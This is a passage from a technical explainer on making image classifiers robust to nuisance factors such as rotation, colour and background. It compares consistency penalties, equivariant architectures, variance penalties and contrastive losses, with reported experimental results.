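| The same, with a KL penalty | 96.2% | 90.7% | 89.3% | 73.5% |
| Worst of ten (adversarial) | 96.0% | 90.4% | 91.8% | 71.2% |
| The same, with a squared-distance penalty | 96.5% | 92.6% | 90.5% | 77.1% |
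| The same, with a KL penalty | 96.1% | 92.7% | 90.4% | 77.5% |
| Equivariant network, standard training | 96.1% | 25.1% | 93.4% | 16.9% |
| Equivariant network, random rotations | 95.1% | 84.9% | 93.1% | 71.6% |

Adding the KL penalty to random augmentation raised worst-case accuracy on CIFAR-10 by 15 points, slightly more than adversarial training achieved without a penalty. It also takes much less computation, because it needs one altered copy per image instead of ten. Adding the penalty to adversarial training also removed about a fifth of the remaining errors.

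The comparison slightly favours the penalties, because Yang, Wang and Heinze-Deml chose $\lambda$ by accuracy on the test images. But they also found that a wide range of values beat training without a penalty, so this choice is very unlikely to explain a gain of 15 points. The range of angles matters more. When Gandikota and colleagues allowed rotations by any angle, the KL penalty raised the worst-case accuracy of adversarial training by only about 1 point.

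Accuracy on the original images rose slightly on SVHN and fell by 1 to 3 points on CIFAR-10, which the theorem partly explains. House numbers are often tilted in real photographs, so learning to read tilted digits also helps on the original SVHN test set. CIFAR-10 objects are mostly upright, and a network with limited data and capacity gains nothing on upright photographs from learning about tilted ones.

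### Equivariant networks

A developer can design a network's architecture to ignore rotation instead of training the network to do so. A function $f$ is equivariant if transforming its input changes its output in a predictable way, $f(t(x)) = t'(f(x))$, and invariant if the output doesn't change. The equivariant network in the table applies each filter in four orientations, 90 degrees apart, and in mirror image. Rotating a photo by 90 degrees only rotates and reorders the resulting features, and pooling over the orientations removes the remaining difference.

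This guarantee does not cover a rotation by 20 degrees, so the network scored only 16.9% in the worst case when trained without rotated images. With them it reached 71.6%, which is 13 points above an ordinary network with the same augmentation but below an ordinary network with the KL penalty. On SVHN, two other architectures designed to straighten the image first reached 79.3% and 84.2% with augmentation, while an ordinary network with random augmentation and the KL penalty reached 90.7%.

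An equivariant architecture and a consistency penalty can also work together. Wang and colleagues averaged CIFAR-10 accuracy over rotations of up to 60 degrees in either direction, in 15-degree steps. With worst-case augmentation and a squared-distance penalty, an ordinary network scored 71.1% and an equivariant one 73.8%. Without the augmentation or the penalty, the ordinary network scored 45.4% and the equivariant one 38.5%, so the training method made far more difference than the architecture.

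Recent work extends these designs to vision transformers. Ông and Bökman (2026), in *A Unified Framework for Vision Transformers Equivariant to Discrete Subgroups of O(2)*, built transformers equivariant to flips and rotations in fixed steps. Preliminary results on aerial photographs, which have no natural "up", suggest this improves accuracy when training data are scarce. The transformer in *Alias-Free ViT* (2025) tolerates shifts by fractions of a pixel and was more accurate than several standard designs on ImageNet under worst-case shifts.

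Singhal and colleagues point out that such architectures don't extend to changes like a new 3D viewpoint, which no simple operation on the pixels can reproduce. Augmentation is more flexible, but they note that it works poorly for rare classes and can lower accuracy on some others. The alternative is to undo the transformation before classification, as orbit mapping does.

### Training on the extremes only

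Wang and colleagues asked how well a network copes with transformations between those it has seen. In the rotation test, the training angles were only 0 and 60 degrees. For contrast, they trained on the original image and its negative, and tested on those two and on darker versions with all pixel values divided by 2 or 4. These are the shares of images classified correctly in every version:

| Training | MNIST, rotation | MNIST, contrast | CIFAR-10, rotation | CIFAR-10, contrast |
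|---|---|---|---|---|
| No augmentation | 28.9% | 26.0% | 15.3% | 54.5% |
| Augmentation | 93.6% | 95.4% | 49.0% | 77.7% |
| With squared distance | 95.1% | 97.4% | 51.1% | 83.4% |
| With KL divergence | 94.5% | 88.4% | 46.6% | 79.5% |
| With cosine similarity | 93.5% | 97.9% | 47.0% | 80.7% |

Training on two angles is nearly enough for digits but not for photographs. Wang and colleagues also give a theoretical argument for training on the extremes, but it assumes that the network's outputs differ most between the two extreme versions. Engstrom and colleagues found that networks often fail at scattered angles in between, so drawing angles from the whole range is safer.

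Augmentation accounts for most of the improvement, and the squared-distance penalty adds 1.5 to 6 points. On MNIST, the rotation gain is clear, but the contrast gain of 2 points is within the variation between the three training runs. Wang and colleagues chose the weight of each penalty using the same worst-case accuracy they report, which slightly favours the penalties over plain augmentation.

The KL penalty did worse than plain augmentation in two of the four columns, although it performed best in Yang, Wang and Heinze-Deml's CIFAR-10 experiments. They suggest that KL works better because it is an upper bound on the squared distance between probabilities, but this explanation is doubtful because their squared-distance penalty applies to logits rather than probabilities. The squared-distance penalty is the safer one to try first because it improved on plain augmentation in both studies.

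### Measuring invariance separately

A network can classify every version of an image correctly and still give the versions rather different outputs. Wang and colleagues' invariance score detects this. For a dataset with $t$ versions of each image, it finds an image's $t$ nearest neighbours within its class, by network output, and measures the share that are versions of the same original. The image counts as one of its own neighbours, so the lowest possible score is $1/t$. With five angles the minimum is 20%, and the MNIST network trained without augmentation scored 20.6%.

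The score can disagree with worst-case accuracy because it compares two distances: between versions of one image, and between different images of the same class. Suppose a network gives these probabilities for the digit 7:

| | Network 1, upright | Network 1, tilted | Network 2, upright | Network 2, tilted |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| First 7 | 99% | 97% | 30% | 31% |
| Second 7 | 98% | 96% | 10% | 11% |

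Network 1 classifies every image correctly, but its output for each image is closer to an output for the other digit than to the output for the other version of the same digit. Its invariance score is 50%, the lowest possible with two versions. Network 2 has a perfect invariance score but misclassifies every image.

In the MNIST contrast test, the cosine penalty similarly raised worst-case accuracy from 95.4% to 97.9% compared with plain augmentation, but lowered the invariance score from 37.5% to 26.3%. Cosine similarity compares only the direction of two output vectors. If a darker image gives logits with the same direction but half the length, the predicted class stays the same and the penalty doesn't increase, even though the outputs are far apart. For a classifier, worst-case accuracy matters more. The invariance score is more useful if another program will use the outputs, for instance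 to search for images of the same object.

A network can give the same output for an image and its transformed copy while relying on different parts of each. Jiao, Chen and colleagues (2026), in *Consistent Evidence, Robust Recognition*, penalise this mismatch directly. They first search for a small set of image regions that is enough for the network to recognise the object, then train the network to rely on the corresponding regions, in the same order, after a flip or rotation. The gain on ImageNet was small for a fairly complicated procedure. Average accuracy on transformed images rose by 0.55 points for one network and 0.33 for another, while accuracy on the originals fell by at most 0.3 points.

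### Photos of the same object

The methods so far need software that can simulate the nuisance factor. The conditional variance penalty of Heinze-Deml and Meinshausen also works with real photos, as long as some of them show the same object. Suppose the training set contains $m$ groups of images that share both a label and an object, such as photos of one person wearing glasses. The penalty is the average variance of the network's logits within these groups:

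$$C(\theta) = \frac{1}{m}\sum_{S} \operatorname{Var}_S(f_\theta), \qquad \operatorname{Var}_S(f_\theta) = \frac{1}{|S|}\sum_{x \in S} \big(f_\theta(x) - \bar f_S\big)^2$$

where $\bar f_S$ is the mean output in group $S$. An image without a partner forms its own group and adds nothing. For a pair with outputs $a$ and $b$, the variance is $(a-b)^2/4$, so this is the squared-distance penalty again with a different constant.

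A linear model shows why a few pairs can be enough. Suppose the nuisance factor adds a linear combination of $q$ fixed patterns to each image, and two photos of one object differ only in that combination. A very strong penalty forces the score $x^\top\theta$ to be equal for both photos, so $\theta$ must be orthogonal to their difference. Once these differences, taken across the pairs, span all $q$ patterns, $\theta$ is orthogonal to all of them, and changing the nuisance factor cannot affect the score. Heinze-Deml and Meinshausen prove that this classifier approaches the best possible loss under arbitrarily large shifts, while the loss of ordinary training grows without limit.

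Fifty pairs among 20,000 images were enough for the penalty to work in an artificial task of telling adults from children in drawings of stick figures. The children moved more in the training images. On images where the adults moved more instead, the penalty cut the error rate from 41% to 9%.

A second theorem links $\lambda$ to the size of the shift. If $\xi$ measures how far the nuisance factor may move, relative to its natural variation within the groups, then for small shifts

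$$\text{worst-case loss} \approx \text{average loss} + \sqrt{\xi} \times \text{average standard deviation of the loss within groups}$$

A developer who expects larger shifts should therefore use a larger $\lambda$. For developers without a clear idea of $\xi$, Heinze-Deml and Meinshausen suggest the largest $\lambda$ that does not considerably increase the validation loss.

In their test with glasses and image quality, 5,000 of the 20,000 training photographs had a partner showing the same person. The penalty lowered the error rate from 65% to 28% on photographs where the link between glasses and quality was reversed, but raised it from 2% to 13% on those with the original link. The penalty is therefore a good choice for most developers, but not for one who is certain that the link will persist.

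Two photos of one person also differ in pose, lighting and background, so the penalty suppresses these factors as well as image quality. When Heinze-Deml and Meinshausen instead paired each photo with a copy of itself at a different compression level, the error rate on the reversed test fell to 13%. Adding the same copies without the penalty hardly helped, because they all showed people with glasses at low quality and so matched the shortcut. Plain augmentation has to break the correlation to work, but a penalty can help even if the correlation remains.

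The effect of the variance penalty depends on how the images are grouped. In a task of classifying people as men or women, where glasses were the shortcut, penalising variance within each class did not reduce the error rate on the reversed test. Penalising it within groups of photos of the same person cut the error rate from 38.5% to 24.1% when half the grouped photos showed men and half showed women. When all of them showed men, the error rate fell only to 35.7%, so the groups should cover every class.

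For colour, Heinze-Deml and Meinshausen trained a network to tell elephants from horses and paired 250 elephant photos with greyscale copies. Ordinary training on the same images gave an error rate of 24% on normal photographs and 52% on a test set with grey horses and reddish-brown elephants. With the penalty, the error rate was about 30% on both. The network had learned to ignore colour even though the copies were almost the same colour as the originals, but a 30% error rate is still poor for two classes.

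The rotation experiment added between 100 and 5,000 copies of MNIST digits, rotated by 35 to 70 degrees, to 10,000 upright digits. The penalty lowered the error rate on rotated test digits for every number of copies tried. In the main example, the error rate with the penalty was 10%. The paper gives the result without the penalty as "22% accuracy", which may be a slip for a 22% error rate. The penalty is most useful when altered copies are hard to produce, for instance when someone has to photograph each object again.

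### How current models cope with rotation

Large pretrained models were trained on far more varied images than any network above, but Singhal and colleagues note that photographs on the internet mostly show upright objects in good light. *What DINO saw* (2026) includes a test of DINOv2, a widely used image encoder, in which a linear classifier on its features assigned every part of a photograph to an object class. The overlap between predicted and true regions was 0.76 for upright photographs, 0.48 for upside-down ones and 0.46 for those rotated by 90 degrees. The classifier was fitted only to upright photographs, so fitting it to rotated ones as well might reduce the drop.

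Qiu, Meurer and colleagues (2026), in *Semantic Richness or Geometric Reasoning?*, tested six vision-language models, which give text answers to questions about images. The models saw an upright picture together with a rotated one and had to name the object from a list of seven. They were right in 94.5% to 100% of cases, even for sketches. However, a model could name the object from the upright picture alone, so these scores do not show how well it recognises rotated objects.

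The models did much worse when Qiu and colleagues asked whether rotating the first picture could produce the second. On photographs, where guessing gives 50%, GPT-5.2 scored 99.5% and Gemini 2.5 Pro 92.7%, but the small open model Qwen3-VL-8B scored 50.3% because it almost always answered "no". On printed letters rotated by 10 to 90 degrees, GPT-5.2 fell to 74.3% and Gemini 2.5 Pro to 89.3%. The task tests reasoning about rotation, so a model could fail it and still classify every rotated letter correctly.

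The same caution applies to *RotBench* (2025), where the model has to identify whether an image is rotated by 0, 90, 180 or 270 degrees. Qwen2.5-VL-7B was right for 99% of upright images, but for 51%, 5% and 9% of those rotated by 90, 180 and 270 degrees. A perfectly invariant encoder would make this task impossible, so a low score is not evidence that a model classifies rotated images badly.

Augmentation may also help these larger models. *Bias Detection and Rotation-Robustness Mitigation in Vision-Language Models and Generative Image Models* (2026), a thesis, reports that fine-tuning the open model Gemma 3 on rotated images fully corrected its rotation failures. The evaluation used four qualitative labels to rate the model's descriptions, so the result is hard to compare with accuracy figures.

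### How current models cope with recolouring

*ColorBench* (Liang, Li and colleagues, 2025) provides a more direct test for colour. It uses 493 images with questions whose answers don't depend on colour, and nine recoloured versions of each image. These versions shift the hue by 90, 180 or 270 degrees in the whole image, in the object the question is about, or in the largest other region. A model gets credit for an image only if it answers correctly for the original and all nine versions, so the score is a per-image worst-case accuracy.

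The open model InternVL2.5-78B scored highest of the 32 models, at 86.2%. Gemini 2 Flash scored 70.7% and GPT-4o 46.2%, below several models with 7 or 8 billion parameters. When Liang and colleagues prompted the models to reason step by step, GPT-4o rose to 69.9% and Gemini 2 Flash to 73.6%. All these models date from 2024 or early 2025, and newer ones may do better.

These scores probably overstate the effect of colour. Even if colour had no effect, a model that answers each version correctly 92.6% of the time, with independent errors, would get all ten right for only 46% of the images. The score also counts images where the model already fails on the original. A fairer test would also run the model ten times on the original image, and compare how often it gets all ten answers right with and without recolouring.

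## How a contrastive loss works, and why pairing by class alone can keep the shortcut

A consistency penalty alone is lowest when the network gives every image the same output, so it needs a classification loss beside it. A contrastive loss avoids this by pulling the embedding of a reference image, the anchor, towards the embedding of a positive image and pushing it away from the embeddings of several negative images. Whether the encoder ignores colour or rotation depends on which images serve as positives and negatives.

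### From similarities to a loss

The program first scales every embedding to length 1, so that only its direction counts. The similarity of two embeddings is then their dot product, which is 1 if they point the same way and −1 if they point in opposite directions. For an anchor $z$, a positive $z^+$ and $N$ negatives $z_1^-, \dots, z_N^-$, the loss is

$$\ell = -\log \frac{\exp(z^\top z^+/t)}{\exp(z^\top z^+/t) + \sum_{n=1}^{N} \exp(z^\top z_n^-/t)}$$

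where $t$ is a positive number, the temperature. The fraction is a softmax, the same formula that turns a classifier's scores into probabilities. In effect, the encoder has to pick out the positive from $N+1$ candidates by similarity alone, and the loss is small when the positive gets a high probability.

If the encoder maps all images to one point, every similarity is 1 and the fraction is $1/(N+1)$. The loss is then $\log(N+1)$, which is 0.69 with one negative and 5.55 with 255. A consistency penalty would be zero here. Foster, Pukdee and Rainforth (2020), in *Improving Transformation Invariance in Contrastive Representation Learning*, describe the two requirements in terms of distributions. The embeddings of one image's altered copies should lie close together, and the embeddings of the whole dataset should spread out.

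The temperature $t$ controls how much the most similar negatives dominate. Each negative pushes the anchor away in proportion to its softmax probability. If one negative has a similarity of 0.9 to the anchor and another has 0.5, the first pushes 2.2 times as hard as the second at $t = 0.5$, and 55 times as hard at $t = 0.1$. Both temperatures are in common use. *Understanding Self-supervised Contrastive Learning through Supervised Objectives* (2025) uses 0.5 on ImageNet, and *Feature Dropout* (Tamkin, Glasgow and colleagues, 2023) uses 0.1 on small photographs.

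### Two views of one image, or two images of one class

The self-supervised form needs no labels. The best-known version is SimCLR, from *A Simple Framework for Contrastive Learning of Visual Representations* (2020), and it works like this:

1. Make two views of every image in the batch by random cropping, colour distortion and blurring.
2. Pass each view through the encoder and then through a projection head, a small extra network whose output goes into the loss.
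3. Treat the two views of one image as anchor and positive, and the views of other images as negatives.
4. Swap the roles of the two views and average the two losses.

After training, the developer usually drops the projection head and fits a linear classifier to the encoder's embeddings. This last stage is the only one that uses labels.

The supervised form, known as SupCon, uses labels from the start. The positives for image $i$ are all the other images in the batch with the same label. If $P(i)$ is this set, the loss is

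$$\ell_i = -\frac{1}{|P(i)|} \sum_{p \in P(i)} \log \frac{\exp(z_i^\top z_p/t)}{\sum_{a \ne i} \exp(z_i^\top z_a/t)}$$

where the sum in the denominator runs over every other image in the batch. In the task of telling 2 from 7, a red 2 has all the other 2s as positives, and 95% of those are red too.

### An example with shape and colour

Suppose an embedding has only two coordinates. The first is $a$ times the shape, where shape is +1 for a 2 and −1 for a 7. The second is $b$ times the colour, where colour is +1 for red and −1 for green. If $a^2 + b^2 = 1$, the embedding has length 1, and the similarity of two digits is the sum of a shape term and a colour term. The shape term is $a^2$ if the shapes match and $-a^2$ if they don't, and the colour term is $b^2$ if the colours match and $-b^2$ if they don't.

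Take a red 2 as the anchor, a green 2 as the positive and a red 7 as the only negative. The positive has similarity $a^2 - b^2$ and the negative $b^2 - a^2$, so the loss is

$$\ell = \log\left(1 + \exp\left(-\frac{2(a^2 - b^2)}{t}\right)\right)$$

At $t = 0.5$, the loss is 4.02 for an embedding that uses only colour, 0.69 for an equal mix and 0.02 for one that uses only shape, so this choice of images favours shape.

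If the positive is instead a red 2 and the negative is a green 7, the similarities are 1 and −1 whatever the values of $a$ and $b$, so the loss is always 0.02. Colour identifies the positive as well as shape does, so training on this comparison favours neither.

Pairing by class alone produces mostly comparisons of the second type. With a 95% correlation, only 2 × 0.95 × 0.05 = 9.5% of same-class pairs differ in colour. If the program draws the anchor, positive and negative at random from their classes, the comparisons divide up as follows:

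| Colours compared with the anchor | Share of comparisons | Loss, colour only | Loss, equal mix | Loss, shape only |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Positive same, negative different | 85.75% | 0.02 | 0.02 | 0.02 |
| Both the same, or both different | 9.5% | 0.69 | 0.13 | 0.02 |
| Positive different, negative same | 4.75% | 4.02 | 0.69 | 0.02 |
| Average | | 0.27 | 0.06 | 0.02 |

The average loss still falls steadily as weight moves from colour to shape, so the full loss favours shape. Larger batches strengthen this effect. With 128 negatives, about six of a red 2's negatives are red 7s, and an embedding that uses only colour can't separate them from the positive. Even with a red positive, the loss is 2.26 for that embedding and 1.21 for one that uses only shape.

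### Why training can stop short of shape

The example assumes that the encoder has already learned both features and can shift weight freely between them. A real encoder has to learn both from pixels, and colour is much easier to learn. With one negative, learning colour alone lowers the average loss from 0.69, its value when all embeddings coincide, to 0.27. That is 62% of the possible reduction, and the remaining 38% comes from a small minority of comparisons.

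LaBonte and Muthukumar (2026), in *SGD Provably Prioritizes a Shortcut Spurious Feature in the XOR Model*, proved that an early lead of this kind can persist. They studied a two-layer network trained on data where the correct label depends on whether two inputs have different signs, and a third input, the shortcut, usually matches the label. The network learns the shortcut first, and exponentially fast. It then classifies the common examples so confidently that they contribute little to further learning, and the correct feature stays weak. Accuracy tends to 100% on the examples that fit the shortcut and to 0% on the exceptions, even with roughly as much data as the network would need to learn the correct rule without a shortcut present.

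The theorem concerns ordinary classification with the logistic loss, so it is only an analogy for contrastive training. It also assumes that the share of exceptions shrinks towards zero as the number of inputs grows. When the share was constant, as in the digit task, LaBonte and Muthukumar found preliminary evidence that the network eventually learns the correct rule too, although it does not forget the shortcut. Longer training might therefore help. But they assume a fresh batch of data at every step, whereas a real encoder sees the same 500 exceptional digits repeatedly. It can lower the loss by memorising them, as ERM networks do on Waterbirds, which does not help it with new green 2s.

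Pairing by class alone led to a large failure in an experiment with the same 95% correlation. In *SpurCon*, Nadir, Levi and colleagues (2026) generated 7,000 training images of objects with one or two holes, usually with a striped background for one class and a dotted one for the other. They trained a small network with SupCon on top of a frozen pretrained encoder, then fitted a linear classifier. Its accuracy was 98.0% when groups were weighted by their share of the training data, 84.3% on a test set with equal groups, and 61.2% on the worst group. Class-only pairing also leaves a large gap on Waterbirds, and choosing pairs with different backgrounds narrows it.

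### Which factors augmented views remove

In the self-supervised form, a property is very useful for matching two views if the augmentations leave it unchanged, but does not help if they change it at random. Koyama, Miyato and Fukumizu (2022), in *Invariance-adapted decomposition and Lasso-type contrastive learning*, summarise an earlier theorem that, under certain assumptions, contrastive learning separates the "content" that every augmentation leaves fixed from the "style" that at least one of them changes. They treat rotation and colour jitter as two separate families of augmentation, each with its own set of unchanged features.

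Rotating each view by a random angle makes the encoder less likely to record the tilt, and random recolouring does the same for colour. *ArCL* (Zhao, Du and colleagues, 2023) gives the example of an encoder trained on grey digits with random colouring, which should also work on red digits that were not in its training data.

Recolouring also helps when the positives come from the same class. If the program paints every digit red or green at random in the two-feature example, the hard comparisons in the bottom row of the table rise from 4.75% to 25% of the total. An embedding that uses only colour then has an average loss of 1.36, about twice the 0.69 of an encoder that maps everything to one point, so learning colour first no longer lowers the loss.

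Cropping can't train a model to ignore backgrounds. Two crops of a photograph of a duck on a lake usually both contain water, but one may contain little of the duck, in which case the background is more useful than the bird for matching the two crops.

Hamidieh, Zhang and colleagues (2024) tried to measure this in *Views Can Be Deceiving* by training classifiers to tell two groups apart and counting the errors on augmented images. On Waterbirds, the error rate was 25.3% for groups with the same background but different types of bird, and 11.2% for groups with the same type of bird but different backgrounds. On coloured digits, the figures were 31.6% and 8.3%. They conclude that augmentation is more likely to hide the class than the spurious attribute. However, part of the difference on Waterbirds may exist even without augmentation, since types of bird are presumably harder to tell apart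 than lakes and forests.

Encoders trained this way did poorly on the worst group. Hamidieh and colleagues trained them on Waterbirds without pretraining, then fitted the last layer on balanced groups. Worst-group accuracy was 43.8% with SimCLR and 48.3% with SimSiam, a related method that uses no negatives. The lack of pretraining explains much of the low accuracy, since the ERM network that Izmailov and colleagues trained without pretraining reached only 56% after the same kind of refit.

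Balancing the groups during self-supervised training did not reliably help either. Depending on the balancing method, worst-group accuracy changed by −0.3 to +3.0 points on Waterbirds and fell by 5.3 to 10.6 points on coloured digits. This is probably because the positive is always another view of the same image. Balancing changes how often a waterbird on land appears, but both views of it still show land. Hamidieh and colleagues had more success with changing the views inside the network. They removed the smallest weights from the later layers of a copy of the encoder, then used that copy to compute one of the two embeddings. This raised SimSiam's worst-group accuracy on Waterbirds to 56.3%.

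### Feature suppression

An encoder may not learn the core feature even when the augmentations leave it intact. In feature suppression, an easy feature lowers the loss so much that the encoder hardly learns a harder one.

Tamkin and colleagues demonstrated this by overlaying simple symbols on CIFAR-10 photographs and training with SimCLR. A linear classifier on the embeddings recognised the photographed object in 86.2% of the plain images. Accuracy fell to 76.0% when each photograph had a coloured shape on it, to 74.8% with letters and to 58.8% with digits. The encoder learned the symbols because they made it easy to match two views of the same image, even though they were not correlated with the objects.

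A feature suppresses others more strongly if it distinguishes more images. A colour that is either red or green suppresses them weakly, since about half the negatives in a colour-balanced batch share the anchor's colour, whereas a detailed background may be unique to one photograph. Xue, Joshi and colleagues (2023), in *Which Features are Learnt by Contrastive Learning?*, tested this by adding a channel of random bits to images of digits. The more bits they added, the worse the encoder learned the digits.

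Xue and colleagues also identify two causes in a linear model. The first is an embedding with too few dimensions. Many solutions then minimise the loss, and some keep the class feature, but the one with the smallest weights keeps only the features that vary most between images. They suspect that gradient descent tends towards such simple solutions. On CIFAR-100 images with one random bit, widening the network raised accuracy on 20 broad classes from 23.5% at the smallest width to 57.4% at the largest. However, width increases the capacity of the whole network, so the size of the embedding may not explain all of the gain.

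The second cause is an irrelevant feature that takes a different value in almost every image and that augmentation preserves better than the class feature. The smallest-weight solution then leaves out the class feature, however large the embedding is, and only augmentations that disturb the irrelevant feature can help.

When Tamkin and colleagues removed the overlaid symbol from only a modest fraction of the views, the encoder learned the objects better and still learned the symbols well. They also trained a second network to generate the augmentations that made matching hardest. This network often obscured the overlaid digits, and object accuracy on those images rose from 58.8% to 69.3%. Partial removal is too weak to suppress colour altogether, because the encoder still learns the feature.

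### Class collapse

The supervised loss has a different problem, called class collapse. If the model has enough capacity, the loss is lowest when all images of a class have the same embedding and the embeddings of different classes are as far apart as possible. The classes stay separate, unlike when all images collapse to one point.

If red 2s and green 2s shared one embedding, the encoder would ignore their colour, but the loss guarantees this only for the training images. Xue and colleagues proved for a linear model that every minimiser of a supervised contrastive loss gives all training images of a class the same embedding. On new images, some of these minimisers separate the subclasses within each class almost perfectly, while the one with the smallest weights merges them. If the subclasses are colours, an encoder can therefore look invariant on the training digits but give new red and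 green 2s different embeddings, so developers should measure invariance on held-out images.

Collapse can come late in training, which is a reason not to stop too early if invariance is the goal. Xue and colleagues trained a network with SupCon on CIFAR-100, using 20 broad classes as labels, and tested how well a linear classifier could recover the 100 finer classes. Accuracy on the finer classes rose for about 200 epochs and then declined, while accuracy on the broad classes did not decline. The encoder had first learned the distinctions within each broad class and later lost them. Those distinctions don't help predict the broad label, though, so an encoder may be slower to lose a colour that predicts the class.

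Class collapse is harmful when a later task needs the lost distinctions. One remedy is to add the self-supervised loss to the supervised one, which raised accuracy on the finer classes of CIFAR-100 from 26.1% to 41.4%. *The Details Matter* (2022) adds a similar term that pushes images of the same class apart, and reports gains of up to 2.5 points in worst-group accuracy. The term helps indirectly. Because the embeddings keep the differences within a class, clustering can identify likely groups without labels, and a method for improving worst-group accuracy can then use those groups.

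The added self-supervised term works against invariance. Two views of one Waterbirds photograph share their background, so the term encourages the encoder to record it. A developer who adds such a term to remove a shortcut should at least include augmentations that alter the shortcut.

### How invariant trained encoders are

Contrastive training usually reduces sensitivity to the augmentations without removing it. Foster and colleagues trained an encoder with SimCLR on CIFAR-10, distorted the images' colours, and used linear regression to predict the distortion settings from the embeddings. The squared error was 0.0353, against 0.0408 for always guessing the average. The embeddings therefore explained about 13% of the variation in the settings, and a nonlinear predictor might recover more.

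The loss can be low even if the encoder is not invariant, partly because the loss applies to the output of the projection head, which can map two different embeddings to the same output. Scaling to length 1 also hides differences in the vectors' lengths.

Foster and colleagues therefore added a penalty on how fast the encoder's normalised embedding changes as brightness, contrast, saturation and hue vary. Linear regression then did no better than guessing the average. They also tried averaging the embeddings of several altered copies of each test image. With a different contrastive method on CIFAR-100, the penalty raised average accuracy from 57.9% to 58.9%, and averaging over 40 copies then raised it to 64.4%. Averaging is easy to add to a finished encoder, but 40 copies require 40 encoder passes per image. These figures are average accuracies, so the effect on the worst group could differ.

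An encoder can have a low average distance between views and still fail badly on some of them. Zhao and colleagues prove this with a task that has one relevant and one irrelevant input, where the augmentation multiplies the irrelevant input by random noise. They show that the average squared distance between views can be made as small as you like while the encoder's error rate still differs substantially between two strengths of the augmentation. Strengths that rarely occur contribute little to the average, so the encoder can fail at them. In the digit task, it might fail between 40 and 41 degrees. Zhao and colleagues instead generate several views and pull together the two that are farthest apart, which is much like training on the worst of ten rotations.

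Complete invariance can also be undesirable. Tamkin and colleagues point out that repeated brightness shifts eventually turn every image black or white. An encoder that ignored such shifts perfectly would have to give every image the same embedding. They also note that developers could remove hue by converting all images to greyscale, but rarely do because many tasks need colour.

Colour is never needed in the digit task, so converting the images to greyscale is a sensible alternative to a contrastive loss. However, the usual greyscale formula makes pure green about twice as bright as pure red, so the network could use brightness as a shortcut instead of colour unless the developer also rescales every digit to the same brightness.

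## Choosing pairs that differ in the nuisance factor

The obvious fix for pairing by class alone is to draw positives from the same class in the other colour and negatives from the other class in the same colour, so that colour is misleading in every comparison. This requires knowing each image's colour or having a good estimate of it.

### Correct-N-Contrast

Zhang and colleagues get the guess from the predictions of an ordinary network. Their method, Correct-N-Contrast, works like this:

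1. Train a first network with ERM, using strong weight decay or only a few epochs so that it can't memorise the labels.
2. Record its prediction $\hat y$ for every training image and treat it as a guess of the spurious attribute.
3. Start a second network. For an anchor with label $y$ and prediction $\hat y$, draw $M$ positives with label $y$ but a different prediction, and $N$ negatives with a different label but the same prediction $\hat y$.
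4. Swap the roles, so that one of the positives becomes the anchor, and draw new negatives for it by the same rule.
5. Update the second network to lower a weighted sum of two losses, and repeat from step 3.

The sum is

$$L = \lambda\, L_{\text{con}} + (1-\lambda)\, L_{\text{CE}}$$

where $L_{\text{con}}$ is the supervised contrastive loss on the chosen pairs and $L_{\text{CE}}$ is the ordinary cross-entropy loss on the same images.

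In the digit task, a first network that relies on colour predicts "2" for every red digit. The positives for a red 2 are then the 2s it misclassified as 7, which are green, and the negatives are the 7s it misclassified as 2, which are red.

The guess works only for an attribute that predicts the class. Tilts are equally common among 2s and 7s, so the first network's predictions reveal little about rotation, and pairs that differ in rotation have to come from rotation labels or from software. Wrong class labels also cause problems, as they do in Just Train Twice. If someone has labelled a green 7 as a 2, the first network predicts 7, and the method then pulls the image towards the red 2s.

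Zhang and colleagues want the first network to rely on the shortcut, so they choose the one with the largest gap between average and worst-group accuracy on the validation set. They also found that clustering its embeddings often identifies the nuisance factor more accurately than using its predictions. They sort the embeddings into as many clusters as there are classes, then match clusters to classes in the way that gives the highest training accuracy. The first network correctly identified the background of 94.7% of Waterbirds images and the gender of 84.0% of people in CelebA.

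Several details of the method have a surprisingly large effect. On Waterbirds, the full method reached 88.5% worst-group accuracy, compared with 85.2% without the swap in step 4 and 82.4% with a projection head between the encoder and the contrastive loss. The head is useful in SimCLR because it lets the encoder keep information that the loss would remove, but here the aim is to remove it. Training the encoder with the contrastive loss first and fitting the last layer afterwards gave 84.0%. When Zhang and colleagues did this without freezing the encoder, the second stage undid the effect of the first, and the gap between worst-group and average accuracy became about as large as with ERM.

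The choice of the weight $\lambda$ matters less. On the five-colour digits, worst-group accuracy stayed between 74% and 77% for values from 0.4 to 0.9, and dropped to 70.4% at 0.2.

### A bound on the gap within a class

The alignment loss measures how far apart the encoder $h$ puts images of one class with different values of the spurious attribute. For two groups $g$ and $g'$ with the same label, it is the average distance over all pairs of training images:

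$$L_{\text{align}}(g, g') = \frac{1}{n_g n_{g'}} \sum_{x \in g} \sum_{x' \in g'} \lVert h(x) - h(x') \rVert$$

Let $L_{\text{align}}(y)$ be the largest of these values among the groups with label $y$. Zhang and colleagues prove that, with probability at least $1-\delta$,

$$L_{\text{wg}}(y) - L_{\text{avg}}(y) \;\le\; B\,C_1\, L_{\text{align}}(y) \;+\; \max_{g}\; C_2 \sqrt{\frac{8 \log(m_y/\delta)}{n_g}}$$

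where the left side is the gap between worst-group and average loss within class $y$, and $m_y$ is the number of groups in that class. The constants come from three assumptions:

- The last layer is linear and stretches no vector by more than a factor of $B$.
- The loss changes by at most $C_1$ times the change in the scores. For cross-entropy, $C_1 = \sqrt 2$ will do.
- The loss never exceeds $C_2$. Cross-entropy has no upper limit, so it would have to be capped.

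If two images of a class have embeddings a distance $d$ apart, their scores differ by at most $Bd$ and their losses by at most $BC_1d$. Averaging over all pairs bounds the difference between the two groups' training losses by $BC_1L_{\text{align}}$. The square-root term accounts for the difference between the loss on training images and the loss on new ones. The class's average loss is a weighted average of its groups' losses, so the worst group's loss exceeds it by at most the largest difference between two groups.

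The square-root term is large for small groups. With the 56 training images of waterbirds on land, two groups in the class, $\delta = 0.05$ and a loss capped at 1, it is 0.73, so the bound would allow a gap of 73 points even with perfect alignment. Reducing the term to 0.05 would take about 11,800 images in the smallest group. The proof also derives this term from Hoeffding's inequality, which holds for a network chosen independently of the images, but the network has been fitted to these images. It is therefore safer to measure the alignment loss on held-out images, as Zhang and colleagues do in their experiments.

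Even a tight bound would not guarantee high accuracy, because it limits only the gap. An encoder that maps every image to one point is useless, yet it has zero alignment loss and no gap. A corollary covers all classes at once, but it multiplies the average loss by one over the share of the rarest class. Blond people make up 15% of the CelebA training set, so that factor is 6.7, and an average error of 5% would still allow an error of about 34% for them before adding the other terms.

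A high alignment loss does not prove that the classifier relies on colour either, because the last layer may give the colour coordinate a weight of zero. The loss also depends on the scale of the embeddings. Halving every embedding and doubling the last layer's weights halves the loss without changing any prediction.

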